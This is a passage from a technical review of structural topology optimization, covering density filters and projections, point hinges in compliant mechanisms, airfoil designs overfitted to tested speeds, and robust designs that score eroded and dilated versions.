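Bourdin's proof shows that designs on finer meshes approach some solution, but a stiffness problem can have several local optima, and the proof doesn't establish which one the designs approach. The best design might therefore be one that no sequence of meshes approaches. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* largely rules this out by proving that, for every isolated optimum, local or global, some sequence of optima on finer meshes converges to it. This holds for density filters and for a penalty on the density gradient.

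The new proof also uses a stronger kind of convergence. Bourdin's result for the unfiltered density concerns only averages over patches. If stripes alternate between 1 and $-1$, their averages approach zero as the stripes get finer, even though the value is never near zero. Convergence of averages therefore cannot rule out a checkerboard that gets finer with the mesh. The stronger result rules out such checkerboards for the sequences it describes, which supports using the unfiltered density, with its sharper edges, as a guide to the finished shape.

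An optimum is "isolated" if no other optimum lies within some small distance of it. It is not known whether the optima of real SIMP problems are isolated in the sense the proof needs, although they appear to be in many practical cases. The theorem also shows only that a good sequence exists, so a program that starts from uniform grey on each mesh may still end up at a different local optimum.

### From filtered to projected density

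A filter controls detail but blurs every edge, and a smoother filter produces more grey. Talischi and Paulino call this the major drawback of filtering, since SIMP was meant to produce designs without grey.

Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund measure how much grey remains with

$$M_{nd}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}4\rho_e(1-\rho_e),$$

which is 0% for a design made only of solid and void and 100% if every cell has density 0.5. Refining the mesh does not reduce it if the filter radius stays fixed. In Zuidberg Dos Martires and da Silva's cantilever, it stayed at about 26% from the coarsest mesh to the finest.

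The usual remedy is a third density field. The optimizer changes $\rho$, the filter turns it into $\tilde\rho$, and a projection pushes $\tilde\rho$ towards 0 or 1. The simulation then uses the projected density

$$\bar\rho=\frac{\tanh(\beta\eta)+\tanh(\beta(\tilde\rho-\eta))}{\tanh(\beta\eta)+\tanh(\beta(1-\eta))}.$$

The formula raises densities above the threshold $\eta$ and lowers those below it, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it separates them. When $\beta$ is near zero, the formula leaves the density almost unchanged. At $\beta=8$ and $\eta=0.5$, it turns 0.7 into 0.96 and 0.3 into 0.04.

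Lazarov and colleagues show that this chain closely matches electron beam lithography, a process for making very small devices. All three fields correspond to quantities that the manufacturer can control or measure: $\rho$ is the time the beam spends on each point, $\tilde\rho$ is the energy the material receives after the electrons scatter, and $\bar\rho$ is the pattern left when a solvent removes the material whose received energy is above or below a threshold.

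Lazarov and colleagues tested three projections on three problems. The "dilate" projection sends every filtered value above zero towards 1, the tanh projection uses the formula above with $\eta=0.5$, and the third uses harmonic means. The table gives the greyness of each design.

| Problem | Filter only | Dilate | Tanh | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-shaped bracket | 20.06% | 2.63% | 0.93% | 1.10% |
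| Gripper | 31.49% | 12.25% | 2.10% | 5.53% |
| Heat sink | 42.21% | 33.49% | 15.32% | 31.11% |

On the L-shaped bracket, the tanh projection removed nearly all the grey and lowered the compliance from 201.5 to 149.5, because blurred edges use steel inefficiently. The heat sink, a plate that heats evenly and needs conducting material to carry the heat away, still had at least 15% grey under every projection.

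Lazarov and colleagues explain that a projection allows a sharp edge but does not penalize grey. With $\eta=0.5$, a filtered density $\tilde\rho$ of exactly 0.5 projects to 0.5, however large $\beta$ is. If grey improves the score, the optimizer can keep it by holding $\tilde\rho$ at this threshold.

So only SIMP can discourage grey, and it works only while something directly or indirectly limits the material. The limit can be a fixed allowance, as in the bracket, or a penalty on material in the objective, which Talischi and Paulino use. In wave problems, the usual rules cannot penalize grey, so engineers often add the $\rho(1-\rho)$ term directly. They must then choose its weight, which Lazarov and colleagues describe as the main difficulty.

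A limit on material is needed to prevent grey designs, but it isn't always enough. The heat sink, like the bracket, could fill only half its area, yet it stayed grey, probably because heat arises everywhere and every region benefits from some conductor nearby. The ideal network would keep branching into finer channels, and grey material can replace channels that are too thin for the filter to allow. In the bracket, large areas carry almost no load and can become void with little effect on performance. Optimizing the worst case over several altered versions of the heat sink did reduce its greyness to between 3% and 5%.

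Projections can also shift the fine detail instead of removing it. The dilate projection guarantees a minimum width for solid parts but not for gaps. The bracket designed with it had sharp notches where members met, and such notches concentrate stress. Gaps may also be tiny and change with the mesh. Reversing the projection gives the gaps a minimum width but removes that guarantee for the solid parts.

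### Filters without a proof

Sigmund and Petersson describe two ways of dealing with a problem that has no solution. One is to change the problem until it has a solution, show that a mesh approximates that solution, and only then write the program. The other is to put the original problem on a mesh straight away and add rules of thumb to prevent unwanted results. The second usually takes less computation, but they criticize it for producing pictures that people want to see, since the result probably doesn't correspond to any continuous problem. Even when the picture is clean, the engineer can't be sure what the design is optimal for. If a finer mesh changes the layout, the engineer has no stated problem to use in judging whether the change is an error.

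The warning applies to Sigmund's own derivative filter, whose extended version reads

$$\widehat{\frac{\partial c}{\partial\rho_k}}=\frac{1}{\rho_k\sum_i H_i}\sum_i H_i\,\rho_i\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial\rho_i},\qquad H_i=\max\bigl(0,\;r-\mathrm{dist}(k,i)\bigr).$$

The radius $r$ stays fixed as the mesh changes, unlike in the earlier version, which averaged over eight neighbours. Sigmund and Petersson call the method "purely heuristic" and say nobody had proved that a solution exists.

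They defend the heuristic on practical grounds. It takes little extra computing time, adds no constraints, is very simple to program and, in their experience, even helps the search converge. Its designs also closely resemble those from the gradient limit, which, unlike the heuristic, has a proof. This resemblance is the best evidence for the heuristic, because the problem that the gradient limit solves is known.

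Bourdin's density filter and Sigmund's older derivative filter use different formulas. The stiffness depends on the filtered density in Bourdin's problem and on the unfiltered density in Sigmund's. Bourdin's proof is still sometimes taken to justify the older filter as well. In *Filters*, a later summary, Bourdin describes the derivatives of the density-filter problem as exactly those of Sigmund's heuristic, but the 2001 article mentions only "some similarities". The recent convergence analysis leaves out the derivative filter because it does not fit the framework.

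The tension remains in Talischi and Paulino's method, even though a solution is guaranteed to exist. They guarantee it by adding a penalty on the density gradient to the objective. Each step of their algorithm improves the design, smooths it, and then brings any densities outside the range from 0 to 1 back into that range. The algorithm matches an established optimization method if the last operation is done in a particular way. A simpler way departs from that method but gives the cleanest pictures, removing nearly all the grey even under strong smoothing.

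The heuristic filter is still used. *Sequential topology optimization* (2026) applies it to SIMP designs before a second method refines their boundaries, and uses the filter's radius to exclude features below a certain size.

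## Hinges in mechanisms that move by bending

A compliant mechanism is a one-piece device that moves by bending instead of turning on joints. It needs no assembly or lubrication, and in microscopic devices it may be the only practical choice. Reliable pinned joints are very hard to make at that scale (Rahmatalla and Swan, 2005, *Sparse monolithic compliant mechanisms using continuum structural topology optimization*). Most studies use one of two test problems. In the inverter, a force pushes the middle of a plate's left edge to the right, and a point on the right edge should move left. In the gripper, the same push should close a pair of jaws.

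The plate has to bend easily enough to produce a large movement, yet be stiff enough to press on a workpiece. A common way to combine the two demands is to maximize the output displacement divided by the strain energy, the energy stored in the bent material:

$$J=\frac{u_{\text{out}}}{SE},\qquad u_{\text{out}}=L^{T}U,\qquad SE=\tfrac12\,U^{T}KU .$$

The vector $L$ selects the desired movement at the output. *Normalized field product approach* (2024) contains this objective, and *A Generalized Shape Function Approach for Multimaterial Topology Optimization* (2026) still uses an equivalent ratio for the inverter and the gripper.

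### Why the best answer is a linkage

Yin and Ananthasuresh (2003), in *Design of Distributed Compliant Mechanisms*, argue that the true optimum of this objective is a linkage of rigid bars on free joints, not a compliant mechanism. Such a linkage moves a long way under a given force and stores no strain energy.

A seesaw, the simplest inverter, illustrates the argument. Take a rigid bar with two arms of length $a$ and a central joint that resists turning with stiffness $\kappa$. A force $F$ pushes one end, and the other end presses on a workpiece that acts as a spring of stiffness $k$. Balancing the moments about the joint gives

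$$u_{\text{out}}=\frac{Fa^{2}}{\kappa+ka^{2}},\qquad \frac{u_{\text{out}}}{SE}=\frac{2}{F}\left(1+\frac{ka^{2}}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $SE$ counts only the energy stored in the joint. Both quantities rise as the joint gets softer, and the ratio has no upper limit. If $\kappa$ falls from $ka^2$ to a hundredth of that, the output displacement nearly doubles and the ratio grows about fiftyfold.

Low strain energy is only a stand-in for stiffness. Rigid bars on free joints score perfectly on this measure but have none of the bending the engineer wanted. The measure can also penalize useful designs. Hasse (2016), in *Topology optimization of Compliant Mechanisms explicitly considering desired kinematics and stiffness constraints*, notes that some applications need the mechanism to store a certain amount of energy.

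In the checkerboard problem, the engineer wanted stiffness and the simulation miscalculated it. Here, even a perfect simulation would reward the wrong thing. A neck of solid material resists bending in proportion to the cube of its thickness, but resists stretching only in proportion to its thickness. Halving the thickness therefore makes the neck eight times easier to bend but only twice as easy to stretch. That helps when the design needs a joint, so the search would tend towards very thin necks even with perfect physics.

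The simulation's error lets the optimizer make a joint without even a neck. Two solid cells that touch at one corner form a point hinge. As in a checkerboard, the simulated cells can push or pull each other through the shared corner, but only the very soft void cells around them resist their turning relative to each other. Rahmatalla and Swan call these spots "de facto hinges" and attribute them to both the finite element method and the way engineers pose the problem.

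### Testing a point hinge

Yin and Ananthasuresh measured how freely such a hinge turns. They divided a square into four quadrants and made the top-left and bottom-right ones solid, so that the solid regions met only at the centre. They gave the other two a lower stiffness and reduced it step by step. They fixed the right edge of the bottom-right quadrant, applied a force at the square's top-left corner, and calculated its movement in the program ABAQUS.

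The structure became rapidly more flexible as the soft quadrants approached void. It never became a perfectly free joint, because void cells keep a small stiffness, typically $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$ of the solid's, that slightly resists turning. The stress at the hinge was not necessarily high, which was less expected. Yin and Ananthasuresh concluded that optimizers were "exploiting a loophole in the finite element model" and in the way the design variables describe the shape.

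### Why a stress limit misses the hinge

Concentrated bending normally causes high stress, but limiting the calculated stress has little effect on point hinges, because the error that permits them also makes the calculated stress too low. The program calculates stress from how a cell's corners move relative to one another. When two cells turn about a shared corner almost as rigid bodies, each keeps its shape, so the calculated stress stays low. Yin and Ananthasuresh found that stresses at point hinges were usually not large compared with those where the mechanism is anchored.

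They tried to correct for this by making the program detect hinges. It used a formula to identify cells in any of the eight arrangements that can form part of a corner contact, and multiplied the distortion energy of those cells by a very large factor. Distortion energy is the part of the strain energy that comes from changes of shape rather than volume, and engineers use it to predict when metal will yield. The optimizer then had to keep the weighted total below a limit.

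On a mesh of 60 by 60 cells, the layout hardly changed. The optimizer satisfied the formula by adding a cell beside the corner contact, but the bending was still concentrated there.

Yin and Ananthasuresh explain the failure by noting that distortion energy makes up nearly all of the strain energy in these mechanisms. Under a fixed force, keeping distortion energy low means making the mechanism stiffer, and the usual objective already favors low strain energy. The new limit therefore repeated the requirement that had produced the hinges.

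In a footnote they add that stiffness and strength are clearly distinct when the load is an imposed displacement instead of a force. A mechanism that must move a given distance has lower stress if it bends more easily and over a greater length. Later work with imposed displacements, described below, supports this.

### Replacing the hinge afterwards

A workshop cannot make a point hinge, so someone has to redraw it. In 2001, Pedersen and colleagues suggested replacing each hinge with a short, narrow beam. Yin and Ananthasuresh object that the beam is much stiffer than the hinge, so the finished mechanism moves less than the optimizer calculated. The same happens with the seesaw, because a layout chosen for $\kappa$ near zero has to work with a much larger $\kappa$. *Topological synthesis of fluidic pressure-actuated robust compliant mechanisms* (2021) gives the same warning for mechanisms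 driven by air or liquid pressure.

Yin and Ananthasuresh checked this by drawing solid models of three pairs of designs. One design in each pair came from an older formulation and had hinges, which they replaced with narrow beams. The other came from a new objective that spreads the bending out. The hinged designs had appeared to move further in the original optimization, but the ranking generally reversed in the solid models. In one pair, the design from the new objective moved about ten times as far under the same force. Its highest stress was also greater, but would have been lower for the same movement.

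They also milled that pair from polypropylene sheet and found, moving them by hand, that the spread-out design was easier to move. The size of this advantage depends on the width of the replacement beams, which they chose to suit their workshop. Thinner beams would have reduced the advantage but made the part more fragile.

Redrawing can work better if the engineer treats it as a separate design problem. In Rahmatalla and Swan's two-stage approach, the engineer chooses each beam's length and thickness so that the strain stays below the material's yield point and the mechanism still moves as intended. But the rest of the layout still comes from a search that assumed nearly free joints.

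### Banning corners and penalizing sharp turns

The most direct remedy is to forbid the contact. *A simple scheme to prevent checkerboard patterns and one-node connected hinges* (Poulsen, 2002) does this with a single constraint that takes little computing time and also prevents checkerboards. The constraint's value is easy to choose because it should ideally be zero.

The extra cell in Yin and Ananthasuresh's experiment shows that a design can avoid every corner contact and still bend at a neck one cell wide. Poulsen later set a minimum length scale, which also rules out such necks. According to Rahmatalla and Swan, he had more success with it than with an earlier attempt based on wavelets. *Minimum length scale in topology optimization by geometric constraints* calls a minimum length scale crucial for avoiding tiny hinges. But even with a limit on width, the optimizer is still rewarded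 for concentrating the bending, and therefore for making necks as thin as the limit allows.

Yin and Ananthasuresh's second method changes the reward. At each node $k$, their program compares two lines on opposite sides of the node that are parallel before loading, and finds the angle $\theta_k$ between them afterwards. It does the same along the other diagonal to get $\psi_k$. The objective to maximize is

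$$\frac{u_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\displaystyle\sum_k\left[w_k\,(1-\cos\theta_k)+w'_k\,(1-\cos\psi_k)\right]}} .$$

The weights $w_k$ and $w'_k$ are close to one when both cells on the relevant diagonal are solid and close to zero when either is void. For small angles, $1-\cos\theta$ is about $\theta^2/2$, so one large turn adds more to the sum than many small turns with the same total angle. A 10-degree turn at a single node adds ten times as much as ten turns of 1 degree each.

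The new objective removed the point hinges in all three test problems. In one problem, only a few nodes had rotated much before, while the rest of the structure stayed almost rigid. With the new objective, every node's rotation fell within the range previously seen only in the rigid parts. In another problem, the bending was still not truly spread out. Yin and Ananthasuresh suggest that the task may not have allowed it, or that the search stopped at a poor local optimum.

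This worked where the energy limit had failed because the program measured the rotation of the two cells at a point hinge relative to each other. The faulty model, which uses four-node cells, underestimates the stress there but calculates the rotation correctly.

### Making stiffness a real requirement

Other methods discourage hinges indirectly, by requiring more stiffness. Rahmatalla and Swan attach artificial springs to the input and output while the program arranges the material. As they make the springs stiffer, the material becomes more continuous, until the hinges vanish. The seesaw suggests that this happens partly because stiff springs leave little to gain from a hinge. If the spring term $ka^2$ is a hundred times as large as $\kappa$, even a perfectly free joint increases the output by only 1%.

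But the finished device has no springs, and a mechanism designed to work against them may be too stiff without them. Rahmatalla and Swan therefore remove the springs in an outer loop and adjust the total amount of material until the mechanism moves as required against the real workpiece.

*Topology Optimization Design of Multi-Input-Multi-Output Compliant Mechanisms with Hinge-Free Characteristic* (2023) avoids artificial springs by adding the compliance at the inputs and outputs to the objective. These compliances can differ from the output displacement by orders of magnitude, so the program resets their weights at every step. In a device with two inputs, the usual objective produced several hinges with high strain energy around them, and the new one produced none. *Bi-evolutionary Structural Optimization Method for Hinge-Free Compliant Mechanism Considering Geometric Nonlinearity* (Tang,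 Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how far the input and output may move under a unit force. The simulation accounted for large displacements and closely matched the measured behaviour of 3D-printed samples.

Krishnakumar and Suresh, in *Hinge-Free Compliant Mechanism Design via the Topological Level-Set*, attribute hinges more to partly dense cells. Their program classifies every cell as inside or outside the design and simulates only the cells inside. They report hinge-free mechanisms, but they also changed the objective, so their results do not isolate the effect of removing partly dense cells.

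### Stating wanted and unwanted motions separately

A single ratio of movement to energy doesn't tell the optimizer which movements should be easy and which should be hard. Koppen, Langelaar and van Keulen (2021), in *A simple and versatile topology optimization formulation for flexure synthesis*, have the engineer list them. A flexure is a bending part that connects two blocks, allowing some relative movements of the blocks and resisting others. The program imposes each movement in turn and calculates its strain energy $\mathcal{E}$. Because the displacement is fixed, a stiffer part stores more energy. The problem is then

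$$\max_{\rho}\ \sum_{i\in C}\frac{\mathcal{E}_i}{\mathcal{E}_i^{0}}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathcal{E}_j\le\overline{\mathcal{E}}_j,\quad j\in F,$$

where $C$ contains the movements to resist, $F$ contains the movements to allow, and $\mathcal{E}_i^{0}$ is the energy in the starting design. The engineer sets $\overline{\mathcal{E}}_j$ from the force available and the distance required. Unlike the usual ratio, this objective gives no direct reward for making an allowed movement even easier than its limit.

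The method produced recognizable hinges and sliding guides, as well as some layouts that Koppen and colleagues had not found in the literature. The bending was still concentrated heavily in small features, which limited the range of motion and made the parts sensitive to manufacturing errors. This supports the view that simulation is only part of the problem. Even when the engineer states the motions correctly, a thin neck is still a very good way to resist stretching while allowing rotation.

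Koppen and colleagues then limited the stress to 40% of the highest stress in one of their designs. The new design had more hinges, spread the bending more evenly, and was only 8% less stiff against the unwanted movement. The limit could work here because the allowed movement was an imposed displacement, the case that Yin and Ananthasuresh had distinguished in their footnote. Designing the same flexure to tolerate manufacturing errors, by also checking thinner and thicker versions, lengthened the hinges but reduced that stiffness by 68%. The two methods meet different requirements, so comparing these losses doesn't show which method is better.

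*Topology optimization of compliant mechanisms with distributed compliance* (Seltmann and Hasse, 2023) uses limits on stiffness and an adaptive limit on the amount of material instead of stress limits.

### Hinges in current work

Sarkar and Kumar (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Robust Topology Optimization of Design-Dependent Pressure-Actuated Compliant Mechanisms*, still describe point hinges as a very common problem. They optimized pressure-driven mechanisms with four-, eight- and nine-node cells, using a method that also considers a thinned version of each design. For one inverter, the calculated outputs agreed within 2%, but the gripper moved a third further with four-node cells than with eight-node ones. The layouts also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that gap comes from simulation error.

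A newer approach uses the derivatives that the optimizer already computes to look for hinges. Wang, Aage and Sigmund (2026), in *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization*, penalize the largest effect that a small change of material in any one place would have on the output. That effect peaks at a hinge because the whole movement depends on the hinge. They apply the penalty only after a rough mechanism has formed, because early in the search the output may be close to zero or even point the wrong way, and a peak may only mark a useful force path taking shape.

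On an inverter, the standard method of a filter followed by a projection gave a hinge about 3 cells wide, even though the filter radius was 24 cells. A stress limit widened the hinge to about 5 cells, and the new penalty widened it to about 7, at similar peak stress. The stress limit had some effect even though the load was a force, probably because a neck several cells wide contains cells that have to deform, so the stress appears in the model.

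In a three-dimensional gripper with 54 million cells, the penalty cut the peak stress from 95.7 to 50.4 but also reduced the output by 22%, from 37.18 to 28.98. Computing time rose from about 29 to 43 hours. In a smaller three-dimensional inverter, the hinge region became more extended but still contained grey material.

Wang and colleagues also traced the outlines of their two-dimensional designs and simulated the designs again with triangular cells that followed those outlines. The inverters' outputs changed by less than 1%. The peak stress in the standard inverter changed more, because tracing substantially changed the shape of its narrow grey hinge.

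*topAC99* (2026) uses a simpler check, rounding every cell of an inverter to solid or void. The output movement increased slightly after rounding, so it did not depend on grey hinges. Rounding on the same mesh cannot rule out point hinges, though, because they consist of fully solid cells.

### When concentrated bending is useful

Engineers have long made some hinges deliberately. These flexure pivots are narrow sections between stiffer parts, and Yin and Ananthasuresh acknowledge that they are easy to manufacture and common in precision instruments. *Flexure-based Environmental Compliance for High-speed Robotic Contact Tasks* (2022) describes a robot that uses them because they have no play or sliding surfaces, though they have a limited range and are generally less stiff in every direction than ordinary joints. The balance in *Design of an electrostatic balance mechanism to measure optical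 power* (2021) relies on extremely thin notches, and its designers compared the peak stress for three hinge orientations before settling the details.

The choice between concentrated and spread-out bending depends on more than range of motion. According to *Pressure Actuated Cellular Structures* (2019), each load on a concentrated hinge produces only one displacement, but the hinge fatigues sooner under repeated use. Hinges with spread-out bending last longer, but the same load may correspond to more than one displacement. A measuring instrument that moves very slightly may therefore need concentrated hinges, while a gripper that closes a million times may need spread-out bending.

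A design full of point hinges can still be of some use as a sketch. Yin and Ananthasuresh note that it can suggest a linkage a human designer might not have thought of, which the engineer can then build with real joints.

A flexure pivot, unlike a point hinge, has a definite thickness, from which an engineer can calculate its stiffness and stress. A picture of the layout isn't enough to tell which of the two an optimizer has produced. *Gaussian Ensemble Topology (GET)* (2025) presents a slender, hinge-like member in its mechanism as a characteristic feature that enables rotation, and as evidence that the method captures fine detail. Whether that member would serve as a pivot depends on how far the device has to move, and on the member's stiffness and peak stress in a simulation with several cells across its width.

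## Designs tuned to one exact condition, and optimizing for the worst of several

Koppen and colleagues' flexure lost much of its stiffness when they designed it to tolerate manufacturing errors. An optimizer that scores one exact shape under one exact load avoids that loss, but its design may fail if conditions differ slightly from those tested. Wing sections show this clearly because an engineer can recompute the drag at any flying speed after the search.

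### A bump for every tested speed

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve a wing section that Drela had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. The optimizer adjusted the heights of smooth waves added to the section's outline to minimize drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. The lift coefficient is the lift divided by the wing's area and the pressure of the oncoming air, so for a given aircraft in level flight each value corresponds to one speed. Constraints kept the thickness at two places and several other properties at their original values.

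With 40 free variables, drag at the tested speed fell by 13% according to Drela's text, or 16% according to the drag coefficients printed there. But as the number of variables rose, the range of speeds with any improvement shrank almost to nothing, and outside that range the new section was worse than the old one.

At these low speeds, the smooth airflow leaves the wing's surface partway along, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back. This leaves a pocket of slow air underneath, where mixing adds drag. The optimizer had raised a bump that filled the pocket, but the pocket moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower values, the air separates from the bump and forms an even larger pocket. At higher values, the flow becomes turbulent well ahead of the bump, friction rises and the wing soon stalls. Drela blames the problem statement, since the optimizer had correctly solved the problem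 it was given.

Drela then averaged the drag at lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5, giving the second twice the weight. The resulting airfoil had two bumps and was still worse in practice than the original. Using six test points produced an airfoil with six bumps. Its drag penalties between those points were smaller, and it performed slightly better over the lower part of the range. Drela calls this airfoil "rather silly" and doubts that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen it.

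A wing section at higher speed behaved similarly. At Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound), optimization removed the shock wave above the wing and cut the drag coefficient by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112. At lower speeds, the new shape created a strong shock and considerably more drag than the original. Optimizing with tests at four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76 produced an attractive improvement on the original, though slight bumps remained at the four shock positions.

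Drela concluded that the number of test conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of design variables. A simple model shows why. Let $m$ run from 0 to 1 across the range of speeds, and suppose that changes of shape can only move drag from one speed to another:

$$D(m)=D_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\cos(k\pi m).$$

Each cosine averages to zero over the whole range of speeds, so no choice of the $K$ variables $a_k$ lowers the true average drag. Suppose the optimizer instead minimizes the average drag at $n$ evenly spaced speeds, $m_j=(j-\tfrac12)/n$. The values of each cosine at those speeds also add up to zero, until $k$ reaches $2n$. That cosine equals $-1$ at every tested speed and $+1$ halfway between them. With at least $2n$ variables (twelve for six tested speeds), the optimizer can therefore lower the score without limit by increasing $a_{2n}$, while the drag halfway between the tested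 speeds rises by the same amount.

Every extra speed needs its own flow simulation, so large problems take a lot of computation under this rule. The engineer can instead use fewer variables or limit the surface's curvature, which again restricts the possible designs. Drela points out that nobody knows the right number of variables in advance, and that too few may exclude much better designs. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes an early alternative, which minimized drag at one Mach number while limiting it at another. This prevented the usual rise in drag at lower speeds, but by Drela's argument a single extra condition would protect less well if the shape had many more variables.

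### Scoring thinner and thicker versions

In topology optimization, the manufactured shape often differs from the simulated one. *Manufacturing tolerant topology optimization* (Sigmund, 2009) shows a light-splitting device whose holes all came out too large because the electron-beam machine was out of focus. Many fine details merged. Engineers had made the device to celebrate a colleague's retirement, and nobody tested whether it could still guide light.

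Sigmund's remedy was to score three versions of each design (the original, an eroded one and a dilated one) and optimize the worst. Erosion turns a cell to void if any cell within a set radius is void, which thins bars and enlarges holes. Dilation does the opposite. The optimizer uses smooth approximations of both operations so that it can still calculate derivatives.

The first attempt, on the inverter from the previous section, had a loophole. The eroded and dilated versions both moved the output by 2.00, and the original moved it by 2.19. Only the worst score counted, so the optimizer could make the original somewhat worse without lowering the overall score. It scattered checkerboard-like grey patches across the original, which disappeared under erosion but became useful solid material under dilation. The dilated version filled 52% of the plate, although the original was limited to 30%.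 Adding the three scores instead left the dilated version performing poorly. Sigmund settled on scoring only the eroded and original versions, and used a design halfway between them as the drawing for the workshop.

Wang, Lazarov and Sigmund (2011), in *On projection methods, convergence and robust formulations in topology optimization*, gave the method its usual form. Their program filters the densities once and then projects the result with three thresholds. A high threshold $\eta_e$ gives the eroded version, 0.5 gives the blueprint, and a low threshold $\eta_d$ gives the dilated version:

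$$\min_{\rho}\;\max\bigl\{f(\bar\rho^{\,e}),\,f(\bar\rho^{\,i}),\,f(\bar\rho^{\,d})\bigr\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\bar\rho^{\,d})\le V_d^{*}.$$

Here $f$ is the score to minimize, $V$ is the amount of material, and $e$, $i$ and $d$ stand for eroded, intermediate (the blueprint) and dilated. The material limit now applies to the dilated version, so any patches the optimizer adds that matter only there count toward the limit. The program adjusts this limit, $V_d^{*}$, every few steps so that the blueprint ends up with the intended amount of material.

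In one dimension, a filter of radius $R$ gives a density of $\tfrac12(1-x/R)^2$ at a distance $x$ outside a straight edge. This density equals 0.25 at $x\approx0.29R$, so a threshold of 0.25 moves each edge outwards by about $0.29R$, and a threshold of 0.75 moves it inwards by the same distance. The engineer can choose $R$ and the thresholds to match the expected manufacturing errors.

The same calculation gives a minimum size. The filtered density at the centre of a solid bar of width $b$ is $b/R-b^2/(4R^2)$, which reaches 0.75 only when $b=R$. A thinner bar vanishes from the eroded version, so the bar in the blueprint must be at least $R$ wide if the eroded version has to keep it. The charts of this relation published in 2011 had a labelling error, and engineers who used them would have expected twice the true minimum size. Wang, Lazarov and Sigmund (2022), in *Correction*, fixed the labels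 and changed the size in one example from 0.092 to 0.046 of the reference length.

### Why a point hinge loses

A point hinge scores well as drawn, but two opposite quadrants at its shared corner are solid and two are void, so the filtered density there is 0.5. With an erosion threshold of 0.75, the corner becomes void and the mechanism splits in two. Only the very soft material that stands in for void then carries force from the input to the output, so the output barely moves. Because the design is scored on its worst version, that small movement becomes its score, however far the output moves in the blueprint. Dilation also makes the hinge perform worse, because it turns the corner into a solid neck that resists bending.

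How far the method spreads the bending depends on the filter's size. Sigmund found that bending extended along whole bars when the filter's diameter was about the thickness of the bars. With smaller filters, bending remained concentrated in short necks, though no longer at single points.

Larger filters also reduced the movement. Sigmund's robust inverter moved 1.69 with one filter radius and 2.12 with half that radius, compared with 2.25 for an ordinary design. A gripper's movement fell from 0.97 to 0.81. These figures overstate the practical loss, because the ordinary designs relied on hinges that no workshop could make as drawn.

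In their 2016 review, Lazarov and colleagues compare ordinary and robust designs for three problems, using the same type of projection and thresholds from 0.35 to 0.65. Lower scores are better for the first two problems, and higher scores are better for the third, a gripper.

| Problem | Ordinary design | Robust blueprint | Worst robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-shaped bracket | 149.5 | 151.0 | 182.8 |
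| Heat sink | 116.5 | 144.8 | 168.8 |
| Gripper | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The bracket's blueprint lost about 1%. The heat sink appears to have lost much more, but the ordinary version was still partly grey, so no workshop could make it as calculated.

### Computing cost and a condition on the guarantee

Optimizing for three versions takes three simulations at every step. The review gives this extra computation as the main reason industry had not yet adopted the method. For mechanisms, the worst version is normally the eroded or the dilated one, so skipping the blueprint's simulation saves about a third of the time.

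Stiffness problems need only one simulation, because the eroded version is always the most flexible. The program can calculate compliance for that version and apply the material limit to the dilated version, which always contains the most material. This also makes SIMP's penalty unnecessary. A region with a filtered density of 0.5 counts as solid towards the material limit but as void in the stiffness calculation, so grey regions use up material without adding stiffness. On the L-shaped bracket, the run without the penalty ($p=1$) reached a compliance of 148.3, slightly better than the 151.0 at $p=3$.

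The minimum size is guaranteed only if all the versions have the same topology, meaning the same connections and holes. *Minimum length scale in topology optimization by geometric constraints* points out that the robust formulation does not necessarily ensure this. Suppose the filtered density in a bar peaks at 0.55. The bar appears in the blueprint, where it can be extremely thin, but not in the eroded version. If the eroded version works without the bar, nothing forces the optimizer to thicken it. The problem cannot arise in the same way when the goal is stiffness, because such a bar would use material without improving the score.

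Lazarov and colleagues' review lists topology changes in optical devices, acoustics and compliant mechanisms. In one acoustic problem, the optimizer placed material along a ceiling to make part of a room quieter. The filtered design had large areas of intermediate density, so shifting the threshold made whole pieces appear or vanish. Filtering and projecting a second time confined the changes to the edges.

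### Random errors

Manufacturing errors can fall anywhere between the two extremes. *Robust design of large-displacement compliant mechanisms* (Lazarov, Schevenels and Sigmund, 2011) therefore treats the threshold as a random number, much as some robot designers add noise to their simulators. It optimizes the average movement while limiting or penalizing the standard deviation.

The test case was an inverter 300 micrometres long. The ordinary design moved 29.12 micrometres if made exactly as drawn. At a threshold of 0.6 it fell apart, and at 0.4 its hinges filled with material and became very stiff. The table gives the average movement in micrometres over two ranges of error, with the standard deviation in brackets.

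| Threshold range | Ordinary design | Robust design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 11.05 (10.57) | 9.58 (3.46) |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 6.23 (8.84) | 8.96 (5.80) |

The robust design moves further on average only when errors are large. When errors are smaller, the ordinary design does, but its standard deviation is almost as large as its average, so the movement would vary greatly between devices. A manufacturer who could test every device and discard the bad ones might still prefer the ordinary design.

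The random approach can also tune a design to its test points. When Lazarov, Schevenels and Sigmund used only two thresholds to estimate the variation, the optimized design appeared to have a standard deviation of 1.0, but recalculating it with 31 thresholds gave 5.83. They had expected two points to estimate the average well but not the spread, and used 31 in the final stage. According to the 2016 review, designs optimized with few samples may perform badly between them, as Drela's wing sections did.

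A single random threshold moves every edge by a similar amount. Errors that vary from place to place are more realistic. According to the review, they make little difference to stiff structures and compliant mechanisms but can severely change the layout of devices that guide waves.

### Adding stress limits

A mechanism can break even if its movement is robust to manufacturing error. Assis da Silva, Beck and Sigmund (2019), in *Topology optimization of compliant mechanisms with stress constraints and manufacturing error robustness*, found that the peak stress in ordinary robust designs varied unpredictably as the edges moved, even though the output movement stayed steady. They therefore limited the stress in every cell of all three versions, which meant 240,000 limits for an inverter with 80,000 cells.

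The peak stress then stayed nearly constant across the whole range of errors. Stricter limits made the mechanism move less. Designs with stress limits on the blueprint alone moved further, but the inverter fell apart at thresholds above 0.6 and the gripper at thresholds above 0.55.

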